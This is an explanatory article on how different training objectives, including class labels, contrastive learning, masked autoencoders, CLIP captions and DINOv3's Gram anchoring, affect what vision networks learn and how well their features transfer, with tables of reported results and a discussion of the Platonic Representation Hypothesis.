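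Coat colour is irrelevant to the label "dog" but matters to an owner looking for a lost dog, so invariance to colour can be useful for one set of classes and harmful for another. A person who didn't notice the dog's colour can look at the photo again with the new question in mind, but an ordinary classifier with fixed weights computes the same representation of the photo whatever the question.

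## What changes when the training task is broader

If a network trained to predict class labels learns little else about a photo, training it on a task that depends on more of the picture should teach it more that is useful for other tasks. This is hard to test because developers who choose a broader task usually also choose a larger network and many more images.

### What four broader tasks reward

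SimCLR, a method from 2020, trains a network to tell individual photos apart. The training program makes two altered versions of every photo, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. The network has to match each version with its partner among versions of many other photos. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, give the usual loss for such contrastive methods:

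L = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / Σ_k exp(q·k/τ) ]

Here q is the representation of one version, k⁺ is the representation of its partner, and τ is a temperature. The sum runs over the partner and the versions of other photos. Suppose τ is 0.1 and a photo of a white dog has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner, 0.9 with a second white dog and 0.1 with a teapot. The loss is 0.69. If the network lowers the similarity with the second dog to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.02. Training with the label "dog" would not push the network to separate the two dogs.

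A masked autoencoder hides most of a photo's patches and learns to fill in the missing pixels from the rest. To fill in a dog's hidden leg, the network has to represent the dog's posture and coat colour. But the loss counts every pixel equally, so a small collar affects it far less than the surrounding lawn. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe masked autoencoders as good starting points for fine-tuning, and add that later methods learned higher-level features by predicting a representation of the hidden patches instead of their pixels.

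CLIP trains an image network and a text network together, using a contrastive loss that rewards them for matching each photo with its own caption. If a batch contains "a whippet on a sofa" and "a whippet on a beach", the image network has to represent the background as well as the breed. Representing details that captions rarely mention, such as which way the dog is facing, does little to reduce the loss.

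Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn to remove noise from pictures by predicting the noise that was added, often with a caption as a guide. Every visible detail can affect the prediction error, so training puts some pressure on the network to represent each one. Generators usually also differ from classifiers in architecture and training images, so the effect of the training objective is hard to isolate.

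### The same photos with a different objective

*What Makes Instance Discrimination Good for Transfer Learning?* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compares ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different objectives. Each trained for 200 epochs with the same kinds of random alteration to the photos. One network learned from class labels with cross-entropy. Another learned to tell photos apart with MoCo-v2, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR. A third used a loss the researchers designed. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with a linear classifier, and standard scores out of 100 for finding or outlining objects after fine-tuning the whole network.

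| Training | ImageNet | Finding objects (PASCAL) | Finding objects (COCO) | Outlining objects in streets (Cityscapes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, cross-entropy | 77.3 | 46.2 | 38.9 | 78.8 |
| Telling photos apart | 67.5 | 48.5 | 38.7 | 78.6 |
| Labels, with images of a class kept distinct | 68.9 | 48.8 | 39.4 | 78.8 |

Contrastive training, which teaches a network to tell photos apart, helped on PASCAL but not on COCO or Cityscapes. The difference on PASCAL came largely from the label-trained network drawing its box in the wrong place more often. Zhao and colleagues also reconstructed photos from each network's last convolutional features. The reconstructions from contrastive networks showed whole pictures, with objects at the right size and position, while those from the label-trained network were missing large regions, probably because its features mainly described the parts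 that distinguish the classes. This evidence consists of example pictures rather than scores.

The third network used labels only to decide which photos to push apart. Its loss leaves out other photos of the same class, so it neither pulls two dogs together nor separates them. In the example with the white dogs, the loss is 0.0003 wherever the network places the second dog. This network did better than the purely contrastive one on all four measures. In a separate test with five new classes and five labelled photos of each, the same method reached 77.2% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for cross-entropy and 73.3% for MoCo-v2.

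Zhao and colleagues conclude that ordinary training transfers less well because it makes the network represent images of a class alike, which is also the concern behind supervision collapse. Their experiment supports this explanation but doesn't isolate it, because the new method also replaced cross-entropy with a contrastive loss. It transferred better but was 8 points less accurate than cross-entropy on ImageNet itself.

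A contrastive task is broad only if the alterations are strong enough. When the program only flipped the photos, a linear classifier on the contrastive network reached 6.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70.9% for the label-trained network. Flipping a photo doesn't change its colours, so the network could probably match the versions by colour alone. Random cropping raised accuracy to 53.0%, and changes to colour and sharpness brought it to 67.5%.

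In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) provide another matched comparison, between a convolutional network with 693 million weights trained on ImageNet with labels and the same network trained on ImageNet without them. For the training without labels, they used SwAV, which groups images into clusters and trains the network to predict the same cluster from different versions of a photo. They also trained the network with SwAV on a billion random Instagram images, which shows the effect of changing the data. The table gives the percentage accuracy of classifiers trained on the frozen networks.

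| Training | ImageNet | Scenes | Plant and animal species | Position of a simple shape | Orientation of a simple shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet | 80.6 | 56.0 | 47.2 | 95.1 | 75.8 |
| SwAV, ImageNet | 78.4 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 95.7 | 75.2 |
| SwAV, Instagram | 76.0 | 61.9 | 47.2 | 95.5 | 75.9 |

Training without labels improved scene recognition by 4 points, as expected, since the labels name only objects. It made almost no difference for species, position or orientation. Position was already easy to read from the label-trained network, which fits the earlier evidence that classifiers retain it.

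For some purposes, the training images mattered more than the training objective. Goyal and colleagues matched each photo of a face to the most similar face in another collection. For photos of women, the match was also a woman 67.5% of the time with the label-trained network, 62.1% with SwAV trained on ImageNet, and 86.7% with SwAV trained on Instagram images.

A self-supervised network can serve several tasks if it represents different properties in different directions. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* tracked four training methods and found that the variation within classes shrank sharply along the directions that separate the classes, while the total variation fell much less. On artificial images whose colour, background, shape and size varied independently, the directions for these four properties became nearly perpendicular, so a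 change of colour hardly affects a linear probe for shape.

### Adding language to class labels

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) add something that ordinary labels lack, information about how the classes are related. They pass a short description of each class through a frozen language model and add a second term to the classification loss:

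L = L_cls + λ (1/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²

For a batch of N images, S_v contains the similarity between the visual representations of every pair of images, and S_l contains the similarity between the descriptions of their classes. The constant λ sets the weight of this term. If the descriptions of "dog" and "wolf" have a similarity of 0.7 and those of "dog" and "teapot" 0.1, the term penalises the network for placing wolves and teapots equally close to dogs. The researchers call this explicit guidance. Their other method, implicit guidance, inserts a frozen block of a language model between the vision network and the final classifier, without an extra loss.

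The table gives some of the accuracies in percent. In the last two columns, the test images break a correlation found in the training images, either between gender and hair colour or between birds and their backgrounds.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | Faces | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.8 | 77.0 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 12.5 |
| Explicit guidance | 95.1 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 18.2 |
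| Implicit guidance | 93.4 | 74.1 | 60.0 | 75.9 | 20.2 |

Explicit guidance improved every score, though only slightly on the two CIFAR collections. Implicit guidance helped more against the shortcuts but lowered accuracy on both CIFAR collections. Even with guidance, the networks misclassified about four in five waterbirds on land. Gowda and colleagues trained the implicit version with a different optimiser, which may explain part of the difference between the methods. They tested only classification.

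Explicit guidance also doesn't reward the network for distinguishing members of a class. All photos of whippets share one description, so their similarity in S_l is 1 and the extra loss pulls their representations together, whereas finer labels would push some of them apart.

### Blind spots of contrastive training

Training a network to match altered versions of a photo can make it ignore whatever the alterations change. Xiao and colleagues measured this with ResNet-50 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They rotated photos by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained a linear probe to identify the rotation. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

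| Training | Rotation identified (%) | ImageNet classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| MoCo | 61.1 | 81.0 |
| MoCo, with rotated versions | 43.3 | 79.4 |
| Separate spaces, with rotated versions | 65.2 | 80.2 |

Adding rotation to the alterations made rotation much harder to read from the network. The label-trained network retained the most information about rotation, so the task of telling photos apart is not broader than classification in every respect.

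Xiao and colleagues' remedy, shown in the last row, gives the network several output spaces during training. In the rotation space, two versions of an image count as a match only if they have the same rotation, so the layers underneath have to preserve the angle. With separate spaces for colour and rotation, accuracy on plant and animal species rose from 36.2% to 44.0%, while accuracy on the ImageNet classes fell from 81.0% to 79.2%.

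Altering the training images doesn't always make a network lose the information that was altered. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, contrastive networks were trained on randomly cropped photos, yet the reconstructions still showed objects at the right size and position. Colours were less accurate, which could matter for identifying birds. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that common alterations often remove information that later tasks need, and argues that learning to ignore irrelevant information can't fully explain why contrastive methods work.

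### Pictures that CLIP confuses

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) searched ImageNet and another large collection for pairs of images that look clearly different but that CLIP represents as nearly identical. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, a self-supervised network. They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, and most multimodal language models from 2023 scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

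The differences fell into nine groups, including direction, number, viewpoint and written text. Larger CLIP-type networks did substantially better than smaller ones on only two groups, colour and the state of an object. On direction, none of the ten networks tested matched more than 27% of the pairs with the right descriptions. Across all groups, a network with 5 billion weights matched 33.3% of the pairs correctly, while one with a fifth as many weights matched 39.3%.

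Because Tong and colleagues chose the pairs because CLIP failed on them, these scores don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary photos. The search also used DINOv2 as the reference, so it could not find differences that both networks miss. However, the models' errors did follow CLIP's, with a correlation above 0.7 across the nine groups for two models that used CLIP to process images.

As DINOv2 features replaced a larger share of CLIP's, a language model answered more of the visual questions correctly but became worse at following instructions. Giving the model both sets of features side by side improved its vision without this loss.

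### Local detail that fades during training

DINOv3, a self-supervised network from Meta with 7 billion weights, lost local detail during long training on its original task. It was trained both to represent different crops of a photo consistently and to predict the representations of hidden patches. Siméoni and colleagues found that its accuracy on ImageNet kept rising throughout training, but its ability to outline objects declined after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level.

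The patch representations had become more like the summary of the whole image. A patch of grass could therefore resemble a patch of the dog standing on it, making the dog's outline harder to find. The network had learned the local detail and then overwritten it, at least in a form that a linear probe can recover.

The researchers' remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the network with an earlier copy of itself:

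L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is the current representation of one patch, scaled to length 1, and X_G contains the earlier copy's representations of the same patches. The products give the similarity of every pair of patches. Suppose the earlier copy gave a dog's ear and back a similarity of 0.8, and the ear and the grass 0.1. If the current similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, there is no penalty for the ear and the back, and the penalty for the ear and the grass is (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. The representations can keep changing as long as these similarities stay the same.

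Adding this loss late in training improved the outlines within 10,000 steps. With the best version, the score on ADE20k, a collection of labelled scenes, rose from 50.3 to 55.7, and the error in estimating depth fell from 0.307 to 0.281. ImageNet accuracy dropped only from 88.2% to 88.0%. Using a copy from after a million steps made the results worse, because that copy had already lost much of the detail.

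Later results were more mixed. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested Gram anchoring with an older DINO network as the anchor. In a medium-sized network, this improved the matching of points between views but had mixed effects on how well probes could read the patches' appearance. In a larger network, probes could read appearance more easily in the deep layers, but matching didn't consistently improve. The anchoring loss compares patches only within one view, so it doesn't require a dog's ear to have the same representation in two different photos.

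### Better features before the last layer

Training on captions can leave useful knowledge in the middle layers of a network. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-weight network on 5.4 billion captioned images and a smaller set of videos, using the same kind of loss as CLIP. Its middle layers matched or came close to specialised networks at answering questions about images, finding objects and estimating depth. In most cases, performance fell sharply towards the last layer.

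They then connected a language model to different layers and trained the combination further. On questions that require reading text in images, the average score was 65.9 with layer 47 and 56.6 with layer 50, the last layer. For writing captions, which is closer to the original training task, the last layer was slightly better, at 116.7 compared with 115.7.

This resembles the tunnel effect in classifiers, although the network learned from captions rather than a short list of classes. DINOv2's ability to read text also declined somewhat towards its last layers. Bolya and colleagues suggest that the final layers of their network mostly turn general features into a single summary that can be matched with a caption. Improvements to training raised the best layer's object-detection score by almost 10 points over ordinary CLIP training, while the last layer's score soon stopped improving. The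 researchers used further training to bring the general features to the output.

### Do more tasks leave fewer possible representations?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola gave a general argument for broad training. A representation that is adequate for many tasks must be adequate for each of them, so adding tasks can only reduce the number of suitable representations. Suppose a representation of a photo can record any, all or none of species, coat colour and setting. Of the eight combinations, four include species, two include species and coat colour, and one includes all three.

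The argument is sound, but adding a task narrows the choice of representations only if that task requires information that the others don't. For example, learning to name more breeds may never require a network to record the setting. Even a thousand tasks give a network no reason to represent a detail that none of them requires.

Huh and colleagues also proposed that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the networks are converging on.

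In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that common measures of similarity can exaggerate the trend. Some measures give unrelated representations a higher score as the networks get wider. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

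To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the images for one network so that they no longer corresponded to the other's, then measured how much similarity remained. After this correction, the trend in overall similarity largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same images close together, but the distances between those images did not match. The measure of shared neighbours is less affected by chance because, with 1,000 images and ten neighbours for each, unrelated networks would share only about 1% of neighbours.

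Researchers dispute the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying it to the highest score over all layers can remove the trend, and conclude that overall convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ both in what they compare and in whether they use close neighbours or all the images.

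Similarity can also come from architecture. In a study of language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. That result may not apply to image networks.

Even networks that converge strongly could all be missing the same important details about an object. Networks that agree on ordinary photos can also differ on other images, such as the metamers that only one network recognises.

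### Vision encoders and multimodal models in late 2026

Self-supervised networks are now standard general-purpose vision encoders, which supply image representations to other systems. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark for ultrasound images, uses four smaller versions of DINOv3 as strong baselines. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, uses Gram anchoring to protect the local structure needed to outline cells and other parts. Encoders that learn from captions remain important in systems that must connect images with language.

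Developers also combine the two kinds of training. Siméoni and colleagues added a stage that aligns DINOv3 with text, and they describe AM-RADIO, a single network that learns from CLIP, DINOv2 and a network trained to outline objects. Combining objectives can fill gaps left by one of them, but it doesn't show which part of the training produced a particular ability.

Current multimodal models are much better than the ones Tong and colleagues tested in 2023, and most of the models tested in *More Accurate, Less Human* beat people at its grouping task. But that task tests a different ability from the questions about pairs that CLIP confuses, so it can't show which of the nine weaknesses current models have overcome.
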